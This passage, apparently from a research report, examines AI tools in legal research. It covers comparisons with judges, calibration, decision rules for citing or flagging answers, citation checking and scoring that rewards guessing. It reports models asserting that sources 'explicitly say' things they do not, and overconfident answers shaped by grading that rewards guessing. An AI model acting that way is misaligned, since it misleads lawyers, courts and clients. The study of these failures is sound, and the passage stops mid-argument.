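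If Hart is right, 70% confidence in the correct answer to an open legal question is meaningless, because the court has not yet made the answer. If Dworkin is right, a correct answer already exists, but competent lawyers would still disagree about whether the tool had found it, so nobody could check the tool's calibration. On either view, the tool should present any figure as a forecast of how a named court will rule, or leave the figure out and set out the arguments.

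### A model that always followed the law

The car-accident case comes from an experiment by the legal scholars Klerman and Spamann, who gave 61 US federal judges 50 minutes to decide whether Kansas or Nebraska law applied. The judges read the facts, a memorandum from each side and the authorities cited. The case had eight versions, which differed in three ways. The court sat in either South Dakota or Wyoming, and Wyoming has a firm rule that the law of the accident state governs. The accident happened in either Kansas or Nebraska, and both parties lived in the other state. The facts made either the injured woman or the driver more sympathetic. Posner and Saran gave GPT-5 the same materials, 25 times for each version.

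GPT-5 reached the legally correct result in all 200 runs, and the judges did so 52% of the time. Sympathy had no significant effect on either. But the judges seemed reluctant to cap the woman's damages. They applied Kansas law in 31% of cases, although the law called for it in 46%.

On one reading, the model is more reliable. Two litigants with the same facts would get the same result from it, and Posner and Saran found its written opinions clear and accurate throughout. Google's Gemini 3 Pro also scored 100%. Weaker models did not, and an overall score can hide a rigid habit. For example, GPT-4.1 scored 50% by getting every South Dakota case right and every Wyoming case wrong, apparently because it favoured the parties' home state whatever the local law required.

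The other reading is that the law allows discretion and GPT-5 did not account for it. "Legally correct" depends on Klerman and Spamann's assumption that South Dakota's standard always selects the law of the shared home state, which Posner and Saran doubt. They quote a judge who chose Kansas law because the crash, the car rental and the medical treatment were all in Kansas, and they are not sure that such a ruling is wrong. If the standard permits either answer, some of the judges' "errors" were legitimate decisions.

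The results for the separate versions allow a fairer comparison. The judges followed the law an average of 77% of the time across the four Wyoming versions, where the rule leaves little room for choice, and 45% of the time across the South Dakota versions. (These figures do not average to the overall 52% because the groups were of unequal size.) On the Wyoming cases alone, GPT-5's lead shrinks from 48 percentage points to 23, which is still a substantial advantage in applying a clear rule.

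The South Dakota result is the more worrying one for a research tool. One way to gauge a model's confidence is to repeat a question many times and see how often the answers agree. GPT-5 chose the shared home state in all 100 South Dakota runs, on a point that Posner and Saran consider open. Agreement between runs shows only that the model is consistent, so a lawyer can't use it to judge whether the law is settled. However, the experiment forced a choice between two states, so GPT-5 might have described the point as arguable if asked.

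In the war crimes experiment, GPT-4o decided more like 91 law students than like the judges, since the model and the students both followed precedent and ignored sympathy. Posner and Saran take this as a sign that the model judged worse than the professionals, because few people would prefer students as judges. That inference is weaker than it looks, because students could be better than judges at ignoring an irrelevant fact and still be worse at most of the job.

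### Verdicts that shift with order and advocacy

A model that gives the same answer each time it reads the same case papers may still change its answer when their order changes. In *Legal Decision Biases in GPT*, Bessis, Wills and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 to rate the defendant's guilt from 1 to 10 in six simplified Polish criminal cases. The evidence in each case stayed the same, but the incriminating part came either first or last. Putting it last raised the average rating by 1.23 points for GPT-4o and 0.23 for GPT-5.2. In an earlier study of the same cases, the same change raised the ratings of human participants, who included judges and prosecutors, by 0.84 points.

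The newer model was therefore steadier than the people. All three became less steady when they also had to give an interim rating halfway through, with gaps of 1.80 points for GPT-4o, 0.60 for GPT-5.2 and 1.77 for the people. The effect of order also grew when Bessis and colleagues told GPT-5.2 to be ready to justify its rating from the details of the case.

The quality of the advocates also affects how AI models rule. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, took 15 appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland in which the judges had disagreed with one another. Four AI models wrote arguments for each side. Twenty models or settings, including three of those four, acted as judge in 24,000 trials. The advocates took sides at random, so each would have won about half the time if advocacy made no difference. The strongest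 beat the weakest in 63% to just over 90% of trials, depending on the judging model.

Some of that is proper, because a right to be heard is worth little if no argument can move the judge, and a stronger advocate may have found a better point. But a judge who sides with the stronger advocate nine times in ten favours whoever can afford one. Suttle (2026) adds in *Judge Dread?*, an article for Irish lawyers, that without a similar experiment on human judges, nobody knows whether they are easier or harder to sway.

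A change of verdict is harder to defend when the two sides merely swap places. In Suttle and Lillis's trials, swapping them changed the winner between 11% and 58% of the time. Models also vary from one run to the next, which alone could explain Gemini 3.1 Pro's 11%. It doesn't explain Claude Sonnet 4.5's results well. On its higher reasoning setting, that model gave its usual answer 97% of the time when it read no arguments, so two runs should disagree at most about 6% of the time. Swapping the sides changed 18% of its results. The comparison is rough, since reading arguments may make a model less consistent.

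The 58% figure is for GPT-5-nano on its lowest reasoning setting, which was also one of the hardest models to persuade. Suttle and Lillis suspect that it resisted strong arguments because it could not tell them from weak ones. A designer who looked only at resistance to persuasion would have rated it highly.

A lawyer usually argues with a tool without an opponent present. When Suttle and Lillis gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an argument against its own earlier answer, it switched sides 11% of the time if it read the argument afresh, and 55% of the time if the argument came as a reply to what it had just written. GPT-5.1 switched slightly less often when the argument came as a reply, 11% of the time rather than 17%. A lawyer who persuades a tool to change its answer has therefore learned little about whether she is right. These models are about a year old or more, and newer ones may be steadier.

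### Whether judges should keep the decisions that call for judgment

Even if a future tool were steadier than any of these and more accurate than most judges, there would still be reasons for it to leave sentencing, credibility and discretionary decisions to judges. Suttle argues that citizens can accept public power over them as equals only if someone is accountable for its use. The parties are also owed a decision that answers their arguments, and a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its result. Eric Posner made that point in an April 2026 lecture, reported in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* When a case could go either way, he said, "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it". In *The Consistency-Acceptability Divergence of LLMs in Judicial Decision-Making*, Zhang and Xu (2025) make the related argument about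 legitimacy that consistent decisions do not help a court if the public will not accept them.

But human judges can be biased and inconsistent, and knowing that a judge is accountable does little for a person the judge has wrongly jailed. In the war crimes experiment, judges were harder on the unsympathetic defendant, although sympathy was legally irrelevant, and none of them mentioned it in their reasons. Three of the 31 reached a decision that contradicted their written reasoning, though they had only an hour. *Law is vulnerable to AI influence; interface design can help* cites another laboratory study in which an arbitrary number affected sentences at least as much as precedent did. Training helps with some biases. *The impact of legal expertise on moral decision-making biases* compared 45 criminal judges and 60 criminal lawyers with 64 other people, and found that gruesome language swayed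 the professionals less.

The strongest example, which Posner and Saran describe, is a 2018 study by Kleinberg and colleagues of bail decisions in New York. The law required judges there to consider only the risk that a defendant would not return to court. A statistical model predicted that risk better than the judges did. The researchers estimated that using the model instead could have cut the number of people jailed by 41.9% with no increase in crime.

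This is a good reason to give judges the model's estimate, but a weaker reason to let the model decide. The model did better at predicting something that later events could confirm. How much risk justifies locking someone up is a different question. Most states tell judges to weigh several factors in answering it, so their decisions can't be scored against a single outcome. Most judges probably should defer to the tool on the prediction itself. Nielsen and colleagues cite a finding that only about 10% of judges outperformed an instrument for predicting reoffending.

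The argument from reasons is less secure than its supporters suggest, since judges can also leave out what influenced them. Accountability is a better ground for deferring to judges. A party can appeal against one judge's mistake, and another judge may not repeat it, whereas a model that many courts share could repeat the same mistake in all of them. A tool can defer and still help with human inconsistency. It can show the range of sentences in comparable cases, or flag that a draft order departs from a precedent, and leave the result to the judge.

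Deference is hardest to justify in small disputes governed by a fixed rule. Posner and Saran can imagine AI deciding some of these, subject to review by a human judge, although some statutes forbid judges to delegate decisions. But Nielsen and colleagues hypothesize that judges will use AI most in hard cases, where it is also more likely to fail. Their example is Kevin Newsom, a federal appeals judge who had to consider whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping" under an insurance policy. He consulted chatbots after thinking about the question for "hours and hours (and hours)" and finding that dictionaries did not settle it.

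## Estimating confidence and deciding whether to answer, flag or decline

A tool that leaves sentencing to the judge still has to handle questions that a source can settle, such as whether a case supports a lawyer's claim. Its answer may be wrong, so the designer needs an estimate of how likely it is to be right and a rule for acting on that estimate. The rule takes a few lines of arithmetic, but getting a good enough estimate is much harder.

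### How sure is sure enough

Suppose a tool has found a case that seems to support a lawyer's point, and the probability that it really does is *p*. The tool can cite the case outright or flag it for her to check first. Citing the case does no harm if it supports her point, but if it doesn't, the error may reach a court. Flagging the case wastes her time only if it supports her point, because otherwise she needed to check it. Count an unnecessary check as one unit of harm and a wrong citation as *k* units.

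On average, citing the case costs (1 − *p*) × *k*, and flagging it costs *p*. Citing is cheaper when the first figure is smaller than the second, which rearranges to:

*p* > *k* / (*k* + 1)

If a wrong citation is exactly as bad as an unnecessary review (*k* = 1), the threshold is 0.50. It rises to 0.83 if a wrong citation is five times as bad and to 0.91 if it is ten times as bad. At *k* = 5 and *p* = 0.80, the expected harm is 1.0 from citing and 0.8 from flagging, so the tool should flag the case even though it is probably right.

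Statisticians have long studied the trade-off between errors and refusals, and *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) traces its formal treatment to Chow. If the designer assigns a penalty of 1 to every review, including those that catch a mistake, the threshold shifts slightly to 1 − 1/*k*, which is 0.80 at *k* = 5 and 0.90 at *k* = 10.

The tool can also decline to answer, and whether that is better than flagging depends on how often the lawyer overlooks flags. Suppose she overlooks one in ten, and that finding a case herself takes three times as long as checking one the tool shows her. The expected loss from flagging is then *p* for wasted checks plus (1 − *p*) × 0.1 × *k* for the errors she overlooks, while the expected loss from declining is 3*p*. At *k* = 10, the tool should cite the case when *p* is above 0.90, show it with a flag when *p* is between 0.33 and 0.90, and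 withhold it when *p* is below 0.33. If she overlooks half the flags, the range for flagging shrinks to 0.71–0.83. A designer who expects users to ignore warnings should therefore withhold far more of the weak answers.

All these thresholds assume that *p* is calibrated. Suppose *k* is 5 and a tool assigns a confidence of 0.90 to 100 answers, of which only 60 are right. Since 0.90 is above the threshold, the tool gives all 100, and the 40 wrong ones produce a loss of 200 units. Flagging all 100 would have produced a loss of 60. An underconfident tool wastes effort by flagging answers that are right. If it assigns 0.75 to 100 answers, of which 95 are right, it flags them all, for a loss of 95 units. Giving them all would have produced a loss of 25.

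A badly calibrated confidence figure can still be useful if right answers tend to get higher figures than wrong ones. The designer can then find a cut-off by experiment instead of reading the figure as a probability. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) describes one method. The designer uses questions with known answers to measure the error rate among accepted answers at each cut-off, adds a margin for sampling error, and keeps the loosest cut-off at which the total stays below a chosen limit.

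The guarantee covers only new questions that resemble those in the set. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* notes that a model's raw confidence can become unreliable when the subject changes, and it offers no such guarantee for its own method on a new set of questions. A cut-off that works for federal employment cases may let through too many errors in state tenancy law.

### Asking the model how sure it is

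The simplest way to estimate *p* is to ask the model for it. This works with any chatbot and costs almost nothing, but the figure is usually too high. For *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) registered their plan in advance, then tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions. The models' average confidence in their preferred answers was 88%, but only 79% of those answers were correct.

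That nine-point gap understates the problem for legal research, because the models were most overconfident on difficult questions. They were underconfident on science trivia and school reading tests, but overconfident on logic puzzles from the law school admission test, where they averaged 58.6%. Another set of questions asked them to guess a stranger's age at death. When the guess had to be within a year of the truth, their average confidence was 34.2%, but the real chance of success was 9.6%. Models that reason at length before answering were better calibrated on the lifespan questions overall, with an average expected calibration error of 0.04, compared with 0.15 for the others.

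A more accurate model does not necessarily give more reliable confidence estimates. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and Huang, 2026) tested 15 leading models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions, and the most accurate model was not the best calibrated. Small models, which a law firm might run on its own computers to keep client documents private, are worse calibrated. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong.

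Models also tend to be more confident in an answer when it is their own. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports cases in which a model assigned a wrong answer close to zero confidence when the user had proposed it, but up to 60% when the model had. Designers might therefore get a better confidence rating by presenting the draft answer as somebody else's, though this would not make the rating calibrated.

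A lawyer can't tell from the quality of the prose whether an answer is correct. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) scored 11,055 written answers from 15 models for relevance to the question and for correctness. The correlation between the two scores was 0.08, so a relevant answer was hardly more likely to be correct than an irrelevant one. The models worked without internet access, and only 53% of the numbered legal provisions cited in their answers supported the claims they were cited for.

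Telling a model to say "I don't know" when it is unsure leaves the threshold up to the model, which may set it poorly. Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, asked models about little-known facts, all of which had answers. Without special instructions, GPT-5 mini answered 97% of the questions and got 53% of those answers wrong. With permission to say "I don't know", it answered only 29%, and 22% of those answers were wrong, but it withheld more than half of the answers it would have got right. A small Llama model given the same permission answered almost none of the questions.

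Zong and colleagues' own method uses a prompt that instructs the model to state its confidence, lists some principles about truthfulness, and gives the scoring as +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and +0.4 for "I don't know". With those scores, a model should answer only when it is more than 70% sure. GPT-5 mini answered 56% of the questions, and 36% of its answers were wrong. A calibrated model that followed the scoring would have got less than 30% of its answers wrong. Across the three models tested, the method separated right answers from wrong ones better than the alternatives on average, but for GPT-5 mini a plain cut-off on stated confidence did slightly better. Including the scores in the prompt changes how often a model answers, but a designer can't rely on it to produce the intended threshold.

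### Reading the probabilities of fixed options

A language model assigns a probability to every word it might write next. If a question has lettered options, software can read the probability of each letter instead of asking the model to describe its confidence. Decision models are products that use this method. They take a question and a list of options, and return a probability for each option.

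The method works only for questions with a fixed list of answers. For example, "Does this passage support this sentence?" can be answered yes, no, or not stated, but an open question such as "What is the law on notice by text message?" has no such list. The method also requires access to the probabilities, which some vendors withhold. Zong and colleagues could not get them for GPT-5 mini or Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

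These probabilities are not always reliable either. Demir cites studies which found that decision models often overstate the probability of their first choice, that their calibration changes with the wording of a question, and that one such model, Jev, can return high confidence when the prompt leaves out the information needed to answer.

The list of options can change a model's answer. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, added "Unknown" as a third option to true-or-false logic questions. Three models chose it 34.5% of the time on average, and their accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points. Adding an irrelevant word such as "Cerulean" instead had nearly the same effect. One model's output described its choice of "Cerulean" as a placeholder for uncertainty. Adding "Unknown" to four-option questions made little difference.

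Ling and colleagues treat these abstentions as a bias, because the models got about 66% of the same questions right when they had to choose between true and false. But guessing would have got 50%, and 66% is below the threshold of 0.83 for *k* = 5. At that value of *k*, the models were right to abstain on these questions as a group, even if an extra option is a bad reason to abstain. At *k* = 1 they should have answered. A designer who adds "not stated" to a yes-or-no citation check should measure how often the model chooses it when the passage does settle the question.

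### Asking the same question several times

Agreement between repeated runs is another possible signal, although GPT-5's identical answers in the South Dakota cases did not show that the law was settled. Software can measure agreement without access to probabilities, but ten samples cost about ten times as much as one. Answers also vary in wording, so the software has to group them by meaning. "Thirty days" and "the tenant must give 30 days' notice" belong in one group because each implies the other in context.

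*Semantic entropy* turns the groups into a single number. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) attributes the approach to work by Kuhn and colleagues in 2023 and Farquhar and colleagues in 2024. As *HalluScan* (2026) sets it out, the formula is:

*H* = −Σ *q* ln *q*

Here *q* is the share of answers in each group, and the sum runs over all the groups. If ten answers are all 30 days, *H* is zero. If seven are 30 days and three are 60, it is 0.61. If all ten differ, it is 2.30. A high value suggests that the model is guessing.

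A low value is harder to interpret, because a model that gives the same wrong answer every time also scores zero (*Semantic Energy*, 2025). Such repeated errors are common on hard questions. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 answers to difficult science and mathematics questions, 50 for each question in each run. On the science questions, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of cases, and 48% of those steady answers were wrong. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini was steady in 62% of cases, and 36% of its steady answers were wrong. An 80% agreement rate therefore can't be used as a value of *p*.

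*LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2025) used 500 questions built from federal appeals in which one of the judges had dissented. Each of three models was asked 20 times per question which side should win, with the settings that should make its output most repeatable. Gemini 1.5 gave inconsistent answers to 50.4% of the questions, GPT-4o to 43.0% and Claude 3.5 to 10.6%.

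Claude 3.5 agreed with the real court only 53% of the time, so its consistency did not indicate accuracy. On the questions where its answer stayed the same, it could have matched the court at most 59% of the time, even if it had been wrong every time on the rest. A legal expert who compared contradictory answers from the same model found none of the reasoning unsound. The model had weighed the arguments differently from one run to the next. In cases this close, disagreement between runs can be a sign that the law is contestable, and the tool should set out both sides. All three models are now old, and newer ones may change their answers less often.

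### Checking a claim against its source

All the signals so far come from the model that wrote the answer. Checking the answer against its cited sources adds outside evidence. The tool splits its draft into separate claims, retrieves the opinion cited for each, and uses a model to check whether the opinion supports the claim.

In *When Citations Mislead?*, Demir and Canbaz tested this step on 3,396 claims about 85 decisions of New York's highest court. They modelled the claims on the short notes that lawyers attach to citations. The decision supported some claims and contradicted others, and the rest added something it did not contain, such as a precedent the court never mentioned. They gave seven models the full opinion with each claim, and the best, Gemini 3 Flash, classified 97% of the claims correctly. They had used the same model to extract sample claims from real briefs, and apparently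 to write the test claims too, which may have inflated its score.

The models accepted claims as supported more often when the decision did not address them (15.4% on average) than when it contradicted them (4.3%). The rate for unaddressed claims ranged from 3.7% for Gemini 3 Flash to 48.8% for Llama 3.3. The models also had some trouble telling a majority opinion from a dissent.

Some of the hardest claims were true statements missing from the opinion. One described an appeal as involving "leaving the scene of a personal injury accident". The opinion gave only the number of the statute that creates that offence, and most models accepted the claim, presumably because they had learned elsewhere what the statute covers. Demir and Canbaz count this as an error. A lawyer might not mind here, but a model that fills gaps from memory will also fill them when its memory is wrong.

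Even an imperfect check helps a good deal. Suppose a draft contains 1,000 claims, of which 900 have support in the cited opinion and 100 concern something the opinion does not mention. At the average rates in the study, the check would pass about 880 of the supported claims and 15 of the unsupported ones. Errors would fall from 10% of the draft to under 2% of the claims that pass. The lawyer would review about 105 flagged claims, of which about 85 would be unsupported.

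Results are worse when the right answer depends on a particular page. Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, took real citations from court opinions and briefs and changed either the case or only the page number. Fourteen model configurations caught 93% to 100% of the citations to an unrelated case, but only 37% to 61% of the wrong page numbers in court opinions and 52% to 83% of those in briefs. A wrong page is a less serious error than a wrong case, since the case may support the claim on another page. But Verma gave the models only the text of the cited page, so the test shows how often they accepted a passage because it was about the right subject.

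In one example, a citation for the rule that courts must read a company's statements in context led to a page about competition between Atlantic City casinos. GPT-5 accepted the citation and reported that the page "explicitly says" something it did not. Verma found that GPT-5 had invented support in this way in about two-thirds of the errors it missed. Where the citation came with a quotation, the quoted words did not appear on the page in 92% of GPT-5's misses. Ordinary text-matching software would have caught these, so a tool should not rely on a language model to check quotations.

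Verma also tried a stricter prompt that told the models to check the exact words. The models caught more wrong pages in court opinions, by 10 to 28 percentage points, but also raised more false alarms, by 1 to 25 points. Most had become more likely to flag any citation, valid or not. GPT-4.1 caught 66% of the wrong pages, up from 38%, but also flagged 23% of valid citations, up from 11%.

A passage check also fails if the search did not retrieve the right passage. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) gave models questions about statutes with part of the necessary text missing. In 72.1% of cases, GPT-4o detected that something was missing. HyperClovaX-14B, a weaker model, did so in 43.0%.

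### Looking the case up

A database lookup searches for a case's name and reference without relying on a model's judgment. A match proves that the case exists, but not that it supports the claim.

A failed search is stronger evidence that a citation is fake when the database is more complete. Suppose 5% of the citations in a draft are fake, and the database lacks 10% of real cases. Out of 1,000 citations, the search will fail for all 50 fakes and for 95 genuine cases, so a citation that the tool cannot find has a 34% chance of being fake. If the database lacks only 1% of real cases, the chance is 84%. The tool should flag the citation either way, but only the 84% chance comes close to justifying a statement that the case does not exist.

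American tools have particular difficulty checking citations. Liu and colleagues note that the federal courts charge by the page for records and that commercial services can bill up to $100 per search. Of the opinions their checkers retrieved from free sources, 19.9% had no usable text or no page numbers. Canada's free national database, CanLII, has nearly complete coverage of decisions since 2001, so failing to find a recent case there is much stronger evidence that the case is invented.

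### Asking a second model

A designer can also check whether a different model gives the same answer. This helps to the extent that the two models make different mistakes, and the evidence on whether they do is mixed.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models, especially accurate ones, often give the same wrong answer. Two models from different companies gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. In Manrique and colleagues' study of Colombian law, models that missed a four-option question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of all 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but voting cannot identify which one.

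The New York claims look more promising. Only eight of the 3,396 caused all seven models to fail, and at least three models failed on 8.5% of them. This may be because every model was given the opinion in the New York test, while the Colombian questions tested recall, and models trained on similar texts probably reproduce similar mistakes.

Voting is also a poor way to use a second model to avoid wrong citations, because it replaces one answer with another, and several weak models can outvote a strong one. A tool can instead keep the strong model's answer when the second model agrees and flag it when they differ. This misses errors that both models make, but the weaker model can never overrule the stronger one.

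### What models do when the right holding is missing

Demir tested that arrangement in *Commit or Abstain?* and measured how often each model abstains on its own. He used CaseHOLD, a public dataset of excerpts from US court opinions. Each excerpt cites a case but leaves out the court's short description of that case's holding, which the model has to pick from five options.

Demir added a sixth option to all 5,314 test questions, stating that none of the holdings was correct. In 1,670 randomly chosen questions, he replaced the correct holding with a similarly worded one from another case, so the sixth option became the right answer. The other 3,644 still listed the correct holding. The table gives each model's wrong-commitment rate on the first group and its false-abstention rate on the second.

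| Model | Type | Wrong-commitment rate | False-abstention rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | Decision | 30.1% | 26.2% |
| d1-ultra | Decision | 41.0% | 9.5% |
| pplx-decider | Decision | 56.5% | 1.8% |
| GPT-6 Luna Decisions | Decision | 60.8% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Generative | 37.8% | 4.2% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | Generative | 61.6% | 7.0% |
| Mistral Small | Generative | 65.1% | 7.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | Generative | 67.1% | 2.8% |
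| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Generative | 81.1% | 2.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Generative | 85.6% | 2.1% |

Jev made only slightly fewer wrong citations than Gemini overall, although it looks like the safest model when only questions with no right holding are counted. When the right holding was on the list, Jev picked a wrong one on about 460 questions and Gemini on about 365, as estimated from the published rates. Adding the questions with no right holding brings the totals to about 960 wrong citations for Jev and 995 for Gemini. Jev also declined about 800 more questions that had a right answer than Gemini did. On these figures, Jev's default answers would be the better choice only if a wrong citation were at least roughly 25 times as bad as an unnecessary review.

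A designer can override a decision model's default answer by setting the model to abstain whenever the probability of "none of these" passes a chosen level. Demir measured how well that probability separates questions with missing holdings from the rest, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The four models scored between 0.73 and 0.89. The best was pplx-decider, whose default answers were among the less cautious. When Demir set its threshold to match Gemini's false-abstention rate, it still recognised fewer of the missing holdings than Gemini did (57.7% against 62.2%).

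The decision models' clearest advantage is price. On the original five-option questions, pplx-decider was almost as accurate as Gemini (88.1% against 88.2%) at one fifty-fifth of the cost. But Gemini cost only about 66 cents per 1,000 questions, so the saving matters to someone screening millions of citations but hardly to a lawyer checking one brief. Demir also used Jev's probabilities to train a small model that a firm could run itself.

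In the main test, the generative models gave answers without stating their confidence. Demir ran a separate pilot on 1,000 questions in which GPT-6 Luna also stated its confidence. It picked a holding in 60% of the questions that had no correct option, and its confidence in those wrong picks averaged 91%. The threshold for *k* = 10 is also 91%, so a tool that used the stated confidence without correcting it would have let many of these errors through even under that strict rule. GPT-6 Luna's expected calibration error was 0.29, compared with 0.07 and 0.08 for two decision models on the same questions.

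GPT-6 Luna's stated confidence was still of some use. Rejecting every answer below 90% confidence reduced wrong picks to about the same level as a decision model's veto did. GPT-6 Luna must therefore have stated confidence somewhat below 90% for many of its wrong answers. But a designer would need questions with known answers to find that 90% was the right threshold.

### What a second opinion costs

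Demir tried three ways of combining a generative model with a decision model. In the first, the decision model vetoes an answer if it gives "none of these" a high enough probability. In the second, the *agreement gate*, the tool accepts an answer only if both models choose it and sends everything else to a person. The third saves money by using the decision model first and calling the generative model only when the decision model is unsure. He chose the cut-offs for the first and third methods on 30% of the questions and measured all results on the other 70%.

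When Gemini worked alone, 18.4% of questions ended in a wrong citation and 3.0% in an unnecessary review, where the tool declined although the right holding was on the list. Adding pplx-decider as a gate cut wrong citations to 9.4% but raised unnecessary reviews to 12.7%. The table converts these figures to costs per 1,000 questions. Its last column is for a tool that sends every question to a person, which produces no wrong citations but about 686 unnecessary reviews, because the right holding is on the list for 68.6% of questions.

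| Per 1,000 questions | Gemini alone | Gemini with the gate | Send everything to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong citations | 184 | 94 | 0 |
| Unnecessary reviews | 30 | 127 | 686 |
| Total cost at *k* = 1 | 214 | 221 | 686 |
| Total cost at *k* = 5 | 950 | 597 | 686 |
| Total cost at *k* = 10 | 1,870 | 1,067 | 686 |

The gate prevents 90 wrong citations but causes 97 more unnecessary reviews, so it is worth using if a wrong citation is at least about 1.1 times as bad as an unnecessary review. Few lawyers would put that ratio lower.

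The last column shows that when *k* is above about 6, sending everything to a person is better than using the gate, because 94 wrong citations in 1,000 are too many. A stricter cut-off can do better than either. At *k* = 10, Demir found that the best policy for most pairs of models sent more than half of the questions to a person and reduced wrong citations to 2% or less. A tool this strict would save a lawyer some work, but much less than vendors usually promise.

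The count of unnecessary reviews also understates the lawyer's workload, because it leaves out questions that the tool was right to decline. Gemini recognised about 62% of the missing holdings, and the gate can only raise that share. When these correctly declined questions are added to the 127 unnecessary reviews, at least 320 of every 1,000 questions would end without a citation that both models accepted, and the lawyer would have to look into them herself.

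These totals depend heavily on how Demir built the test. He removed the right holding from 31% of the questions, and nobody knows how often a real search fails to return the right holding. If he had removed it from 5%, Gemini's wrong citations would fall from about 19% of questions to about 11%, and most of them would be wrong choices from lists that included the right holding. A search may also find no usable authority because a later court overruled the case or because the case comes from another state, and the test covers neither situation. The generative models ran at low reasoning settings with one prompt each.

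The models mostly worked from the passage when answering CaseHOLD questions, although they may have learned the answers in training because the test uses published opinions. Gemini picked the right holding 74% of the time when shown only the citation. But when Demir replaced the case names and citations with fictitious ones, accuracy fell by only 0.5 to 5.7 percentage points across the ten models.

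### Who should set the price of an error

The values of 1, 5 and 10 are illustrative, and Demir knows of no study that measures *k* in legal research. A lawyer could estimate it roughly. Suppose checking a citation takes $50 of her time, and one wrong citation in 20 leads to sanctions and other losses of $10,000. The average wrong citation then costs her $500, and *k* is 10. If only one in 200 leads to such losses, the average cost is $50 and *k* is 1.

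Demir argues that the lawyer or firm using the tool should make the choice, not its vendor, because a firm filing an appeal and a person drafting a first motion without a lawyer face different stakes. That is a good argument against a single fixed setting. A vendor also has a commercial reason to prefer a low *k*, since customers see every refusal but may never notice a wrong citation.

But errors also affect people other than the lawyer. Liu and colleagues describe how, when the person filing a document doesn't check it, that work falls to opposing lawyers, law clerks and judges. The client may lose an appeal. A lawyer who considers only her own interests, and who expects courts to miss most errors, could rationally choose a threshold of 0.50 and leave other people to deal with the consequences. It would be safer for the firm or court that buys the tool to set a minimum threshold that individual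 users can raise but not lower. The minimum should be higher for a draft order than for a research memo, because the parties have to obey an order until somebody corrects it.

People without lawyers are the hardest case. A wrong citation can defeat their claim, which suggests a high *k*. But *k* is the ratio of the harm from an error to the burden of checking, and checking is far more burdensome for someone with no legal training and no subscription to a case database. If a review is ten times as burdensome for them as for a lawyer, and a wrong citation does both the same harm, their *k* is a tenth of the lawyer's. Under the formula, the tool would then flag less for the people least able to spot an error. Making checking easier, for example by opening the cited opinion at the relevant passage, would help them more than any change to the threshold.

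## Training tools to abstain when they should

A threshold is only as reliable as the confidence figures it uses. Training can improve those figures and can also teach a model to abstain without a separate check. But much of current training and testing rewards models for guessing.

### Why models guess

Developers build a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word. In post-training, developers adjust it to follow instructions and answer questions well. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue that pretraining makes some errors unavoidable, and that post-training doesn't remove them because of how developers grade the model's answers.

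Pretraining would cause errors even if the training text contained none, because some facts follow no pattern. For example, nobody can work out a stranger's birthday from other people's birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the theory predicts that a newly pretrained model will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Models rarely get capital cities wrong, because those appear many times in the text.

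Case citations fit this account only partly. A trial ruling that nobody has cited is like a stranger's birthday, but well-known cases appear often in training data. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, discuss the same puzzle with book and article references, which models invent even though other works repeat the real ones. They suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database, which is one more reason for a legal tool to look up citations instead of relying on what the model learned in training.

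Grading matters because a model that guesses can outscore one that abstains when unsure. Suppose a model is given 100 research questions. It can answer 70 reliably, and on the other 30 its best guess is right one time in five. If it guesses on those 30, it gets 76 right and 24 wrong. If it abstains on them, it gets 70 right and none wrong. A test that counts only right answers gives the guessing model a higher score, although a lawyer would probably prefer the model that abstains.

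The same thing happens on SimpleQA, a real test of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost all of them and got over three-quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini abstained often and made far fewer errors, but o4-mini still scored slightly higher on accuracy.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests in 2025, and nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, might give it partial credit, but possibly less than it gives a fair answer that contains a hallucination. Some public rankings now take abstention into account. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) lists two, AA-Omniscience and FACTS.

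None of this proves that grading causes hallucination. OpenAI's plain-language summary, *Why language models hallucinate*, accepts that evaluations do not cause it directly. They influence it indirectly, because developers keep the versions of a model that score well.

### Charging for wrong answers

Kalai and colleagues propose a different scoring rule. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points, where *t* is the confidence that the examiner wants a model to have before it answers. If an answer has a probability *p* of being right, its average score is:

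*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

This is positive only when *p*(1 − *t*) > (1 − *p*)*t*, which simplifies to *p* > *t*. The model therefore gains by answering only when its chance of being right exceeds the stated threshold. If a wrong citation is *k* times as bad as an unnecessary review, a penalty of *k* sets the threshold at *k*/(*k* + 1).

Applied to the 100 research questions, the rule reverses the ranking:

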